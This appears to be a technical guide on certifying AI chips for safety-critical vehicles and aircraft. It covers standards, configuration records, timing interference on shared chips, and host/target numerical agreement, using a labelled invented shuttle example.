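Chinese regulators are turning these documents into a condition for selling a car. 董 (2026), in *强标重构安全逻辑，车规芯片迎来溯源大考*, an article from a Chinese motor-industry newspaper, describes three mandatory national standards whose introduction is now beginning:

- GB 39901-2025, for automatic emergency braking in light vehicles
- GB 47955-2026, for combined driver assistance
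- GB 44721-2026, for automated driving systems

These standards have no clause about chips, but each has a binding annex (A, C and D respectively) that requires a review of the functional safety documents. The standards refer to GB/T 34590, China's counterpart to ISO 26262, which developers use to break down the vehicle's safety goals into requirements on its parts. An SoC for automated driving typically gets a requirement between ASIL B and ASIL D. Functional safety documents used to be recommended and customary in the industry, but the new standards make them a compulsory part of approval, alongside track and road tests.

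Xi Wenxia, a chip safety specialist interviewed for the article, explains that the driving tests are not enough because testers cannot reproduce most of the faults that can occur inside a chip. A car that passes every driving test may still behave dangerously when its chip fails.

The article, written by the safety team at the chip maker Novosense, divides the burden of proof among three parties. The chip maker must show that it developed the chip under stated assumptions and that the chip meets its ASIL when they hold. The supplier who builds the chip into a control unit must show that the integration is correct and that the assumptions hold in the real vehicle. The car maker must show that the vehicle achieves its safety goals. Novosense has an interest in where its own responsibility ends, but its account agrees with the conditions that Köhnen attached to the TDA4VM.

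The boundaries are less clear in practice, and the Novosense team says most disputes concern the assumptions of use. In one common case, a customer puts a chip that its maker supports only up to ASIL C into an ASIL D control unit. The maker objects that this is outside the chip's scope, and the customer replies that the scope was unclear. The customer may still be able to use the chip, but has to add safety mechanisms and supply the evidence for them.

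Other disputes are harder to notice. A maker may calculate its failure figures assuming that a watchdog outside the chip monitors it. A watchdog is a timer that resets or stops a processor that fails to report in time. If the customer uses the watchdog inside the chip instead, the maker's figures no longer apply, even though the chip is the same. Novosense recommends a written agreement that names who delivers and who confirms each piece of evidence. Xi suggests fault injection and integration tests for the important mechanisms.

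A chip like the TDA4VH would fall short for the invented shuttle, because its main domain reaches ASIL B and the team needs ASIL C. ISO 26262 allows a team to split an ASIL C requirement between an ASIL B part and an independent ASIL A part. The ASIL A part could be an obstacle sensor that can apply the brakes without the SoC. Splitting does not relax the limits on random hardware failures, so the combination still has to meet the ASIL C figures. The two parts also have to be independent, and a shared power supply could be enough to invalidate the argument.

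### Where the standards stand at the end of 2026

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 still applies, but a new edition is being drafted. ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of part 8, on supporting processes, on 14 October 2026 (ISO, 2026), and a ballot on part 5, on hardware, the same day (ISO, 2026). Part 5 sets requirements for the hardware's design, verification and rate of random failures. Part 8 covers configuration management, the evaluation of ready-made hardware, and arguments from a history of use. The draft exempts systems already under development when the new edition is published, so a current shuttle project could finish under the 2018 edition.

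ISO 26262 also has a part about semiconductors, part 11, but ISO (2018) describes it as informative only, offering possible interpretations of the other parts. A maker can follow its advice, but "compliance with part 11" has no definite meaning.

IEC 61508, the general standard on which many industries base their own, grades rigour in safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4. The second edition, from 2010, remains in force. Voting on the third edition's part 2, which covers hardware, closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC (2026) still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition. Part 2 has no binding requirements for dealing with attackers beyond the analysis of hazards and risks, so evidence of compliance gives little support to the shuttle's fourth claim.

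The most important change for chips is a new part, 2-1, on semiconductors. According to exida, a safety certification company, it has more than 100 pages, up from about 27 on the subject in the 2010 edition. It sorts semiconductors into classes 0, 1 and 2, and clarifies the restrictions on using standard (class 0) chips in a safety system. Buyers of AI hardware should read those restrictions first, because many of the fastest accelerators come from the consumer and data-centre markets. DIN's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems Part 2-1* excludes simple devices, such as single transistors, whose failure modes are well known.

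AI-specific standards add less about the chip. ISO/PAS 8800 adds AI requirements to the existing safety standards for road vehicles, but the hardware requirements still come mainly from ISO 26262. TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first certificate under ISO/PAS 8800 in August 2026. The certificate covers management processes at the car maker Dongfeng, not a product.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks but imposes no requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a design tool (ISO/IEC, 2024). A successor series, TS 22440, is still in draft. According to ISO/IEC, the comment period for its third part, a collection of examples, closed in April 2026.

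### Writing the configuration record

Whichever standard applies, the evidence applies to a chip with particular settings. EASA's purposes in managing these settings are to apply the same ones every time, reproduce them on another unit and change them only in a controlled way. The IET's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) extends this control to data, operating systems, third-party code libraries and the tools used to build the AI.

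The record for the invented shuttle might contain the following entries. A fingerprint here is a short number computed from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the number.

| Item | Recorded value (invented) | Check in the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | Full part number, silicon revision 1.1 | Read the identity at start-up |
| Clocks | Accelerator 1,200 MHz, processor cores 2,000 MHz, automatic scaling off | Count cycles against an outside clock every 100 ms |
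| Power mode | Full power, all sleep states forbidden | Read the mode every 100 ms |
| Cache allocation | 6 MB of shared cache reserved for the pedestrian program | Read the setting every second |
| Active cores | All eight, with the pedestrian program on cores 0 to 3 | Expect a signal from each core every second |
| Firmware | Version 4.2.1 and its fingerprint | Compare the fingerprint at start-up |
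| Accelerator driver | Version 11.0.3 and its fingerprint | Compare the fingerprint at start-up |
| Compiler | Version 9.1, its options, and the fingerprint of the compiled network | Compare the network's fingerprint at start-up |
| Unused functions | Video encoder and second network port switched off | Read their state every second |
| Debug features | Ports locked, tracing off | Read the lock at start-up |

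The compiler is easy to overlook because it runs only on the developer's workstation. It turns the trained network into instructions for the accelerator, and a new compiler version may order the arithmetic differently or move a layer to another part of the chip. Andreasyan and colleagues count qualifying such tools among the largest and least discussed costs of certification, though they are arguing for open processor designs, which they expect to lower that cost. Debug features belong in the record because they can change the chip's timing and because an attacker may try to use them.

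Each entry also needs a reason and a link to the tests that depend on it. For example, the entry "6 MB of cache" could note that the longest delay was 41 ms with 6 MB and 53 ms with 4 MB (both delays are invented). An engineer who later wants to give some of the cache to another program can see how that would affect the delay.

The record should include settings that the team left at their defaults, since a firmware update may change a default without anyone editing a file. The team should also read the values back from a running chip, because the firmware may have rejected values in the settings file or overridden them later.

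### Checking the settings in operation

A correct record is little use if the chip's configuration stops matching it while the shuttle is on the road. Ashmore and Sharp's activities include checking the configuration during operation, which requires two kinds of check. Fingerprints of large files take time to compute, so the shuttle compares them once, before it can move. Settings that can change while the chip is running need regular checks.

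The team bases the interval on how far the shuttle can travel with a wrong setting. At top speed it covers about 0.56 m in 100 ms, which the team accepts for the clocks and the power mode. One second is enough for an unused video encoder, which would take a while to cause harm.

Reading a setting is weaker evidence than measuring its effect. The clock register may still show 1,200 MHz after an overheating chip has slowed down. The shuttle's monitor therefore counts how many accelerator cycles pass in 10 ms, as timed by an independent clock. It should count 12 million cycles at 1,200 MHz, but would count only 8 million if the chip had slowed to 800 MHz.

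The monitor should run on a safety island or a separate microcontroller. If it ran on the processor cores it was checking, the fault that changed the settings could also stop the monitor. When a critical setting is wrong, the shuttle brakes to a stop rather than correcting the value and driving on, because nobody would know why the setting had changed or which results it had affected in the meantime. For settings that cannot affect braking, a log entry is enough, because needless stops annoy passengers and can cause accidents behind the shuttle.

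These checks only compare the chip with the record. If the team recorded a bad setting, the monitor will faithfully preserve it.

### A power-saving mode that delays the brakes

No bench test would reveal the following invented failure. In the laboratory, the shuttle's SoC runs from a mains supply, with the accelerator at 1,200 MHz. Under the heaviest load the team can create, the SoC takes at most 41 ms per image, within the 50 ms limit. The accelerator's arithmetic takes 30 of those 41 ms, and only that part depends on the accelerator's clock.

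On a cold evening the battery falls below 20 per cent, and the operating system's power manager switches the chip to a power-saving mode. Nobody on the team knew this feature was active. The accelerator's clock drops from 1,200 MHz to 800 MHz, so its part of the processing takes 30 × 1,200 / 800 = 45 ms instead of 30 ms. The rest still takes 11 ms, so an image under heavy load now takes 56 ms.

At first nothing seems wrong, because on a quiet road the work takes 33 ms and a new image arrives only every 50 ms. It used to take 24 ms, 18 of them on the accelerator. Then a remote operator opens a video link, the other programs become busy, and each image takes the full 56 ms, so the chip falls another 6 ms behind with each one. A little over eleven seconds later it finishes the 200th of these images, 1.25 s after that image arrived instead of within 50 ms. Each list of pedestrians is still correct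 for its image, but this one comes so late that the shuttle travels an extra 6.7 m before it begins to brake.

The start-up check doesn't help, because the battery was full that morning. A simple watchdog may not help either. If the team set it to trip when more than 60 ms pass without a result, results arriving every 56 ms won't trip it. An outside timer would catch the first late result, but only if it compares each result's arrival time with the capture time of its image. The regular check of the power mode is better because it detects the change within 100 ms, while the road is quiet and every result is still on time.

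Once the team understands the cause, it can disable the power manager and send the shuttle back to its depot at 25 per cent charge. It could instead approve the power-saving mode as a second configuration, with its own record and timing tests. At 56 ms, the mode would fail those tests unless the shuttle kept the video link closed when its battery was low.

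## Showing that results arrive on time

Even with every setting correct, the time the shuttle's chip takes varies from image to image. The pedestrian network shares the chip's caches, interconnect and memory with programs for the video link, the passenger displays and the logs. Because the team has claimed that every list of pedestrians is ready within 50 ms, it has to find out how much the other programs can delay the network, limit that delay, and test whether the limit holds.

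### How programs on one chip delay each other

An interference channel is a shared part of the chip through which one task can delay or disturb another. Caches are a common example. When the video program loads its data, the cache may discard the network's data to make room, and the network must then fetch that data again from the much slower external memory.

Engineers can divide a cache so that each program has its own space, but the programs still share the circuits around it. In *Denial-of-Service Attacks on Shared Cache in Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2019) describe programs that made a task on another core take more than 300 times as long, whether or not the cache was divided. They traced the slowdown to a buffer that holds data on its way from the cache to memory.

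The interconnect can carry only a limited number of requests at once, so some have to wait. The external memory also has a maximum transfer rate. On Thor this is 273 GB/s, so a network with 1 GB of weights needs at least 3.7 ms to read them all once. If other programs use half of that bandwidth, the read takes at least 7.3 ms, even though the network's arithmetic is no slower.

### How long the delays can be

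Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Ripple*, measured how much GPU work slows tasks on the processor cores of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small AI computer whose cores and GPU share one memory. The cores ran four routine robot tasks, such as mapping nearby obstacles and judging distances from two camera images, while the GPU ran a large language model. The robot tasks took 1.7 to 2.5 times as long as without the model. On a server whose GPU has its own memory, the model did not slow them. A GPU can have thousands of memory requests waiting at once, and when the memory is shared, these crowd out the few from the cores. Confining the model to 8 of the GPU's 48 multiprocessors (its groups of small cores) barely helped.

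In that experiment the GPU slowed the processor cores. In *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices*, Swami (2026) timed the network itself, running MobileNetV2, a small image-recognition network, on a Jetson Orin Nano Super. The competing load came mainly from stress-ng, a program that keeps a computer busy. When the network ran on the processor cores, its mean time rose from 14.5 ms to 73.7 ms with the cores 75% loaded, and to 104 ms when memory, disk and Bluetooth load were added. On the GPU, its mean time stayed at 10.6 ms throughout. The network's outputs hardly changed in any of the tests, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the slowdown.

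The steady GPU time is weaker evidence than it looks, because Swami's memory test filled up to 90% of memory capacity, which need not create much memory traffic. *Residual GPU Cache State on Apple M4 Pro* (2026) reports a median GPU slowdown of 16% under heavy traffic from the processor cores. Several networks can also slow each other down. *Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) reports that execution times roughly doubled with four processes on an Orin Nano.

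Processes sharing a GPU can also interfere through the board's power limit rather than through memory, and a diagram of caches and wires would not show this channel. In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) gave each of two copies of a network half of an Orin Nano's GPU. The copies still made each other miss their time limits. Together they drew about 20 W, the most the board allows, and the GPU's clock repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum. On the larger AGX Orin, with the same number of multiprocessors per copy, the same clock speed and more power available, far fewer results were late.

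### From 61 ms to 38 ms

The shuttle's team works in five steps. All its figures are invented.

1. **List the interference channels.** Lesage, Boniol and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures*, sort a chip's parts into those that start a transfer (such as a core), those that answer it (such as memory) and those that carry it (such as the interconnect). The team draws this map from the manual and marks every part that lies on the routes of two programs. It adds the power limit, the storage and the links to the safety island. Sharp, Standish and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a multi-core certification Job-Aid for AMC 20-193*, warn that there may be very many such routes, that some may be undocumented, and that some cores may get preferential access to shared parts.

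2. **Measure the real programs together.** The network takes at most 22 ms on its own and 31 ms with all the shuttle's programs running normally. The second figure is realistic but not reassuring, because the other programs may never have made their heaviest demands at the same moment.

3. **Measure again beside enemy processes.** With these running on the other cores, the network takes up to 61 ms, which breaks the 50 ms limit.

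4. **Mitigate.** The chip's memory controller can reserve part of the memory bandwidth for one group of programs. The team reserves half for the pedestrian program and caps the rest.

5. **Measure once more.** The longest time is now 38 ms, which leaves 12 ms to spare. The team reruns every enemy process, including the harmless ones, since a change that relieves one shared part can put more load on another.

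The value of the result depends largely on which enemy processes the team chooses in step 3. *The Importance of Worst-Case Memory Contention Analysis for Heterogeneous SoCs* (2023) compared several on two chips and found that the most harmful type depended on the hardware. The amount of traffic is also an unreliable guide to harm. On a data-centre GPU, *Mosaic* (2026) found that a competing program did more damage by reading than by writing, and that its total traffic went up as the damage went down. The team therefore needs a set of enemy processes that read, write and copy, using amounts of data that fit in each cache and amounts that don't. It should run them on the accelerators as well as on the cores.

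Step 4 can also fail. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) reports that dividing the cache helped less on NVIDIA's Orin than on a simpler chip, and that two of the divisions made the slowdown worse than leaving the cache undivided. A plausible reason is that each program has less cache to use. Keeping the competing programs on a different cluster of cores worked much better.

Mitigation also restricts the competing program. On the Apple chip, moving that program into the operating system's background class removed any clear slowdown of the GPU, but did so by cutting the program's memory traffic from 189.8 to 15.6 GB/s. The shuttle's team has to check that the video link still works with its smaller share of memory bandwidth.

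Some chips have no bandwidth control. On the DGX Spark, Zhang and Ma found no counter for each program's memory traffic and no way to limit that traffic. They wrote a scheduler that releases the GPU's work in small pieces, which kept late results below 2% for each robot task. That is a good result for many robots, but at 20 images a second, a 2% rate would mean one late list of pedestrians every 2.5 seconds. Asking about bandwidth controls before buying a chip is much easier than working around their absence later.

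### What aviation regulators expect

The US and European aviation regulators have set objectives for this work in two nearly identical documents, the FAA's AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), and EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022). The objectives apply to chips with at least two active cores when the software or the hardware is at DAL A, B or C. As with AMC 20-152A, an applicant may propose another way to comply.

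| Objective | What the applicant has to do | DAL A or B | DAL C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning 1 and 2 | Identify the chip, its active cores and its software; plan the use of shared parts | Yes | Yes |
| Resource usage 1 | Determine and document the settings that let the system meet its requirements, including timing | Yes | Yes |
| Resource usage 3 | Identify the interference channels and verify the mitigation | Yes | Optional in some cases |
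| Resource usage 4 | Show that total demand does not exceed what the chip and its interconnect can supply | Yes | No |
| Software 1 | Show that all programs work correctly and have enough time when everything is running | Yes | Yes |
| Software 2 | Test the exchange of data and control between programs | Yes | Yes |
| Error handling 1 | Detect failures inside the chip and contain their effects | Yes | No |
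| Accomplishment summary 1 | Document how each objective was met | Yes | Yes |

Resource usage 2 is only a pointer to COTS-8, the objective on protecting critical settings.

At DAL C, an applicant may skip the interference analysis if the safety analysis doesn't require robust partitioning, but must then test all the programs together in their final configuration. Partitioning is robust when no program can exceed its share of time or other resources, or corrupt another program's data, whatever the other programs do.

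With robust partitioning, the applicant can time each program separately. If the shuttle had it, adding the door monitor in release 1.1 would not invalidate the old timing results for the pedestrian network. The applicant cannot claim robust partitioning just by reserving memory bandwidth, because the programs still share other hardware. Sharp and colleagues note that some in the industry doubt whether robust partitioning is achievable on multi-core chips.

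The shuttle's team should not treat its ASIL C target as DAL C. ASIL C is one grade below the strictest automotive grade, and the aviation grade in that position is DAL B. There is no official conversion between the two scales, but the team would be wise to do everything in the DAL A or B column.

### The exception for graphics processors

Both regulators exempt interactions between cores whose only connection is an ordinary avionics data bus, which rules out cores that share memory, a cache or an interconnect. The exemption also covers any core that works purely as a graphics processor or co-processor under the control of a core running software, and this wording might seem to include most AI chips.

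That sentence describes members of a category that excludes any core that shares memory. Read alone, it would exempt the GPU in almost any SoC, because a processor core gives the GPU its work. The regulators made the exemption because some interactions produce no interference. That reasoning fits a separate graphics chip with its own memory, but not the DGX Spark, where the GPU more than doubles the time of some tasks on the processor cores even though those cores control it.

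Lesage and colleagues, at the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and at Airbus, reach a similar view of the Jetson AGX Xavier, whose GPU shares the memory controller with the processor cores. They treat the GPU as a source of interference because it starts its own transfers, even though it also takes commands from the cores.

The safer reading is that the exception does not apply when the processor cores and the GPU share memory. An applicant could argue otherwise, because the regulators mention graphics processors without repeating the condition about memory, so the applicant should settle the matter with the regulator during planning. Even if the regulator agreed, the applicant would gain little, since the programs on the processor cores would still need enough time to finish while the GPU is running.

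### Undocumented GPU scheduling

A GPU's scheduler decides when each program's work runs. NVIDIA does not publish all of its scheduling rules, so researchers infer them from experiments. In *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management*, Bakita and Anderson examined nine GPUs from 2016 to 2022, three of them in Jetson chips. They found that three published methods for guaranteeing response times depend on false assumptions.

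One method for guaranteeing when a GPU job will finish assumes that the GPU starts jobs in the order they arrive. However, jobs reach the scheduler through a limited number of channels, by default eight on the desktop systems tested and as few as two on a Jetson board. If ten jobs arrive and there are eight channels, the last two wait, and the tenth may get a free channel before the ninth. The method's formula for a job's finish time leaves out jobs that arrive after it, so the ninth job can finish later than the method guarantees.

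Another method interrupts one program's calculations to let a more urgent program run. On the Jetson Xavier, the GPU schedules memory copies separately from calculations, so the interrupted program can keep copying data and make the urgent one miss its deadline.

These errors matter even to a team that only measures, because it relies on assumptions about the scheduler when it decides what to test. If the shuttle's enemy processes never used more channels than the GPU has, they would not reveal the change of order. A new driver could also add a rule that did not exist during the tests. Bakita and Anderson show that a safe method must account for their rules, but they do not claim the rules are complete.

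Some of the rules lead to simple precautions. On one desktop GPU, two programs took turns of about 2 ms each, although each needed only a fraction of the GPU. *GCAPS* (2024) found that the driver for NVIDIA's embedded GPUs also makes programs take turns, and derived limits on the resulting delay. If the shuttle's network needed 18 ms on such a GPU and the video program was using it too, the network could take about 36 ms. In Bakita and Anderson's test, just starting a second program disturbed the first for about 100 ms. The team should therefore keep other programs off the network's GPU if possible, and otherwise start every GPU program before the shuttle moves.

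### Images that take longer

Many networks do the same number of calculations for every image, but an early-exit network has an extra output partway through and stops there if its confidence is high enough. Suppose a version of the shuttle's network took 12 ms for an empty road and 22 ms for a crowd in the rain. Its average time on a quiet campus would look excellent, but a late answer is most dangerous for the difficult images. The team should switch off the early exit during timing tests so that every image goes through the whole network.

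The work after the network can vary even more. *TrackFlood* (2026) studied a tracker on a Jetson AGX Orin. A tracker is a program that runs on a processor core and matches the objects in each image with those in earlier ones. Its load grows with the number of objects, so an attacker could slow it by filling the scene with false ones. The shuttle could accept at most 200 objects per image, and the team could time the tracker with that many. The shuttle should then brake if there are more, because an object left out might be a pedestrian.

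Very small numbers can also cause delays. In the common 32-bit format, numbers below about 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ need a special representation, and some processor cores take much longer to calculate with them. For example, if a tracker halves an object's score with every image in which the object is missing, a score of 1 reaches this range after 127 images, or a little over six seconds. A five-second test would not reveal the slowdown. Many processors have a setting that replaces such numbers with zero. This removes the delay but slightly changes the arithmetic, so the setting belongs in the configuration record.

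### The delay that logging adds

A log helps the team explain late results, but writing it can also delay them. A program that writes to storage may have to wait while the storage device finishes something else. The chip's tracing circuits, which record what a core is doing, may send their data through the same interconnect and memory that the neural network uses.

Suppose the shuttle's pedestrian program writes a log entry after each image. The write usually takes 0.2 ms, but once or twice an hour the storage device pauses and the write takes 14 ms. If that happens on an image that needed 38 ms, the result arrives after 52 ms and exceeds the limit. The team can have the program leave its entries in memory for a less urgent program to copy to storage. If that memory fills, the shuttle should discard entries and count how many it discards, so that the pedestrian program never has to wait.

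The final timing tests need the same logging as the shuttle in service, because turning it off afterwards would change the traffic on the chip. The shuttle's record specifies that tracing is off, so the team needs another way to time the program. The program can switch a voltage on one of the chip's pins when an image arrives and again when the result is ready, while an instrument outside the chip measures the interval. This adds very little work to the program.

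### Why the longest measured time is not the worst case

The 38 ms figure came from a one-hour run with 72,000 images. In the team's 24-hour run, the longest time was 41 ms. A week-long run might produce a time of 43 ms, and the measurements don't rule out 51 ms.

If late results occurred at random, on average once every eight hours, a 24-hour run would have about a 5% chance of containing none. The team's clean run therefore gives 95% confidence only that late results average fewer than one every eight hours under the test conditions. It provides no evidence about combinations of inputs and traffic that the test did not produce.

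The worst-case execution time (WCET) is the longest time a task can take on the given hardware. Static analysis calculates an upper limit for it without running the program. A tool examines every route through the program, uses a model of the chip to work out how long each step could take, and adds up the times along the slowest route. If the model is right, the limit holds for every input, including those nobody tested.

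However, the limit can be far too high, because the tool has to allow for delays that may never occur together. *Tight Cache Contention Analysis for WCET Estimation on Multicore Systems* (2025) reports that, for one radio-control task, a more precise analysis cut the estimated delay from other cores' use of the cache by 87% and the overall limit by 7.6%, compared with an older, more pessimistic method.

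The model is a greater obstacle for AI chips because it requires details that the makers do not disclose. Lesage and colleagues knew of only a few attempts to build one for a GPU. Sharp and colleagues think a fixed WCET is much harder to establish on modern multi-core chips, and suggest that applicants consider a probabilistic one. Where interference remains, the FAA expects applicants to determine the WCET by analysis and confirm it by testing the actual chip with all its software running.

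Developers can make the analysis easier by generating more predictable code. A compiler can fix the order of the instructions and the place of all data in memory before the program runs, so that neither depends on the input image. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (Faure-Gignoux, Delmas and colleagues, 2025) presents such a compiler for an accelerator with an open design. Each matrix instruction consists of three nested loops with fixed lengths, so an engineer can work out the number of passes from the instruction alone. For example, multiplying two 16 × 16 matrices always takes 16 passes.

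Knowing the number of passes isn't enough to work out how long the accelerator waits for memory it shares with a processor core. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues also ran their code only in simulators, and they used LeNet-5, a very small network by current standards. The approach is still promising for a team that can choose or build its own accelerator.

The shuttle's team bought a closed chip with its maker's compiler, so the team has no reliable model for static analysis and lacks full control over the code. It bases its timing claim on measurements, with a 9 ms margin that it cannot prove is sufficient. If a result ever takes 51 ms, the shuttle has to rely on the timer outside the chip to apply the brakes.

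## Showing that the deployed chip computes what was tested

The team measured the network's accuracy on its workstation (the host). Those results apply to the shuttle only if the SoC in the vehicle (the target) gives the same answers, or answers close enough that the difference doesn't matter. The shuttle's timing logs record when each list of pedestrians arrived, but a list can arrive on time and still differ from the host's list for the same image.

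### Why the same network can give different answers

A trained network, written as a formula, has exactly one correct output for each image, but a chip's output also depends on how the formula is implemented. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) lists what a developer has to add to the formula before the output is fixed to the last bit: the number format, the order of every operation, the approximations for functions such as exponentials, and which circuits perform the operations and how they round. The host computer and the target chip can differ in any of these.

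The number format often matters most. Networks are usually trained with 32-bit floating-point numbers, which developers often convert to 8-bit integers for the target because 8-bit integers need less memory traffic and simpler circuits. This conversion is called quantisation. Suppose a layer's weights lie between −1.27 and 1.27 and the converter uses steps of 0.01. A weight of 1.014 becomes 1.01 and barely changes, but a weight of 0.014 becomes 0.01, which is almost 30% smaller. In a long sum many of these errors cancel, though not reliably for every image. Quantisation can also happen without the developer asking for it. According to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (2023), differences can arise when some matrix multiplications are quantised on the fly to run on an accelerator.

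Library routines can also differ between the workstation and the SoC. For example, both shrink the camera picture before the network runs, but one might keep every second pixel while the other averages each pair. Where a dark pixel (0) sits beside a bright one (200), the first method gives 0 and the second gives 100. A distant pedestrian's leg may be only a pixel wide, so it can disappear from one picture but remain in the other.

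The compiler can also change the result. Many chips can multiply two numbers and add a third in one operation, which rounds once, or in two separate operations, which round twice. The compiler chooses between them, which is one reason the configuration record includes the compiler's version. People can also make mistakes when using the tools that transfer a network from the training software to the compiler. Valot and colleagues always had to adjust the exported network before their code generators accepted it. None of the generators supported one type of layer, so the researchers rebuilt by hand the network that used it.

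### A sum that depends on its order

Computers store floating-point numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change a total. In the common 16-bit floating-point format, the only whole numbers available between 2,048 and 4,096 are the even ones. Take the sum of 2,048, 1 and −2,048:

- (2,048 + 1) − 2,048 gives 0, because the chip cannot store 2,049 and rounds it to 2,048.
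- (2,048 − 2,048) + 1 gives 1.

If this sum were a detection score and the shuttle ignored scores below 0.5, the order of addition would determine whether the shuttle reported a pedestrian. The terms in real sums seldom cancel so completely, and a chip that keeps its running total in 32 bits gets 1 in either order. The differences are usually in the last few digits, but a network passes them on from layer to layer.

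The order can even vary on a single chip. A GPU splits a long sum among many small cores, and if each core adds its share to the total when it finishes, the order depends on which core finishes first. Ashmore and Sharp call this self-interference. The shuttle's team can check for it by running one image 1,000 times, with the other programs busy, and comparing the outputs bit by bit. If the outputs vary, the team can force a fixed order with a setting available in some libraries. That setting can slow the network down, so the team has to choose it before the timing tests.

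Integer sums do not have this problem as long as the total fits. The accelerator that Faure-Gignoux and colleagues programmed multiplies 8-bit integers and adds the products in 32 bits. The largest possible product is 128 × 128 = 16,384, so a sum of up to 131,071 products always fits, in any order. The chip then has to reduce each total to 8 bits, which can be done in several ways. Keeping only the lowest eight bits turns 300 into 44, while capping at the maximum turns it into 127. If the host caps and the target doesn't, the largest values in the network will be badly wrong.

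### Starting with very simple networks

A team that compares only the finished network will find these differences late in the project, when they are expensive to fix. Ashmore and Sharp therefore suggest comparing host and target early, using simple models that are quick to build and analyse. The shuttle's team might use three, each with an answer that an engineer can work out on paper:

- A network that returns its input unchanged shows whether the target has swapped the red and blue values or scaled the pixels wrongly.
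- A network that adds 2,048, 1 and −2,048 gives a clue about the order of addition and the width of the running total.
- A network that adds 1 to 127 in 8-bit arithmetic shows whether the accelerator caps the result at 127 or wraps round to −128.

When the full network's output on the chip later differs from the host's, the team compares the two layer by layer until it finds the first difference. This requires a compiler that exposes the intermediate results. Faure-Gignoux and colleagues abandoned TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, partly because it transforms the network so many times that the steps are hard to trace. Their replacement writes out the result of every step. Buyers of a closed chip can see only the intermediate results that its maker's compiler exposes, so it is worth asking which ones before ordering.

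### Exact agreement or a justified tolerance

The strictest test requires the host and target to produce identical bits, so any mismatch proves that something differs between them. Passing it takes considerable effort. According to Valot and colleagues, a developer would have to work out how the training software does its arithmetic and then reproduce that arithmetic on the target, and the result would hold for only one version of the software.

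The alternative is a tolerance, and the developer has to justify its size. Valot and colleagues derive it from the accuracy the function needs. For any input, the target's error can be no larger than the host's error plus the difference between host and target. For a network that estimates a helicopter's weight, the designers allow a maximum error of 1.0 on the network's output scale. The trained network's largest error is 0.55, so the target may add about 0.45. Other accuracy criteria give smaller tolerances, and the strictest gives 0.008.

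They ran 4,288 test samples through versions of this network on an Intel server and on the NXP T1042, a processor for embedded systems. They then compared the outputs with those of the trained 32-bit network:

| Number format | Hardware | Largest difference | Within 0.008? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | T1042 | 0.0000007 | Yes |
| 16-bit integer | Server | 0.0004 | Yes |
| 14-bit integer | Server | 0.002 | Yes |
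| 16-bit floating point | Server | 0.003 | Yes |
| bfloat16 (fewer digits, wider range) | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 12-bit integer | Server | 0.02 | No |
| 10-bit integer | Server | 0.03 | No |

Changing the processor and compiler barely changed the outputs when the number format stayed the same. Reducing the precision increased the largest difference by a factor of up to about 40,000. However, the tiny figure for the T1042 comes from a cautious set-up, in which Valot and colleagues turned off compiler optimisation and used no accelerator. The effect of precision also depends on the network. With 16-bit integers, the outputs of a second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, differed by up to 0.002, five times as much as those of the first.

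The limit of 0.008 is too high. It comes from R², a criterion based on squared errors, and a small difference changes a squared error more when the error is already large. For the existing error, Valot and colleagues use the trained network's average signed error, 0.017, in which positive and negative errors partly cancel. In the worst case, every difference makes an existing error larger, so the calculation should use the average size of the errors, 0.053. With that value, their figures give a limit of about 0.003. The 32-bit version still passes easily, but 16-bit floating point has no margin left.

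Both networks in the study output a single number, so the study doesn't measure how often a label changes. The invented shuttle's network runs in 8-bit integers, a lower precision than any tested in the study, and outputs boxes with scores. A pedestrian appears on the list if the score is at least 0.5. If the largest difference in score between host and target is 0.02, only candidates with a host score between 0.48 and 0.52 can appear on one list and not the other. If the test images contain 31,000 candidates and 46 are in that band, the team can look at all 46.

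The boxes need their own tolerance. If every edge of a box 100 pixels wide and 250 high moves inward by one pixel, the box keeps 97% of its area. A distant pedestrian's box, 10 pixels wide and 25 high, keeps only 74%. A tolerance in pixels therefore has to suit the smallest pedestrian the shuttle must brake for.

The team can also combine the two kinds of test by writing a host program that imitates the accelerator's 8-bit arithmetic and requiring its output to match the SoC's bit for bit. The tolerance then applies only between the 32-bit network and its 8-bit imitation, which both run on the workstation. This works only if the chip's maker discloses how the accelerator rounds, or if the team can infer it by running simple networks on the accelerator.

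### What the draft aviation standard requires

EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly drafting an aviation standard that covers this step, numbered ED-324 by EUROCAE and ARP6983 by SAE. Under the draft, a developer designs, trains and checks the network, then writes an unambiguous description of it that leaves out anything needed only for training. The engineers who implement the network on the target hardware work from this description and must preserve its meaning. The 2023 paper on formal description calls this semantics preservation and treats it as the draft's main objective for implementation.

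A developer who shows that the deployed chip computes what was tested does not have to repeat all the design-phase checks on the chip. The draft does not specify a method for showing this, but Valot and colleagues propose a tolerance calculation. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that checking individual software and hardware items cannot establish that the implemented network matches the trained one. The developer therefore has to assess this after integration, even if the compiler and chip are both certified.

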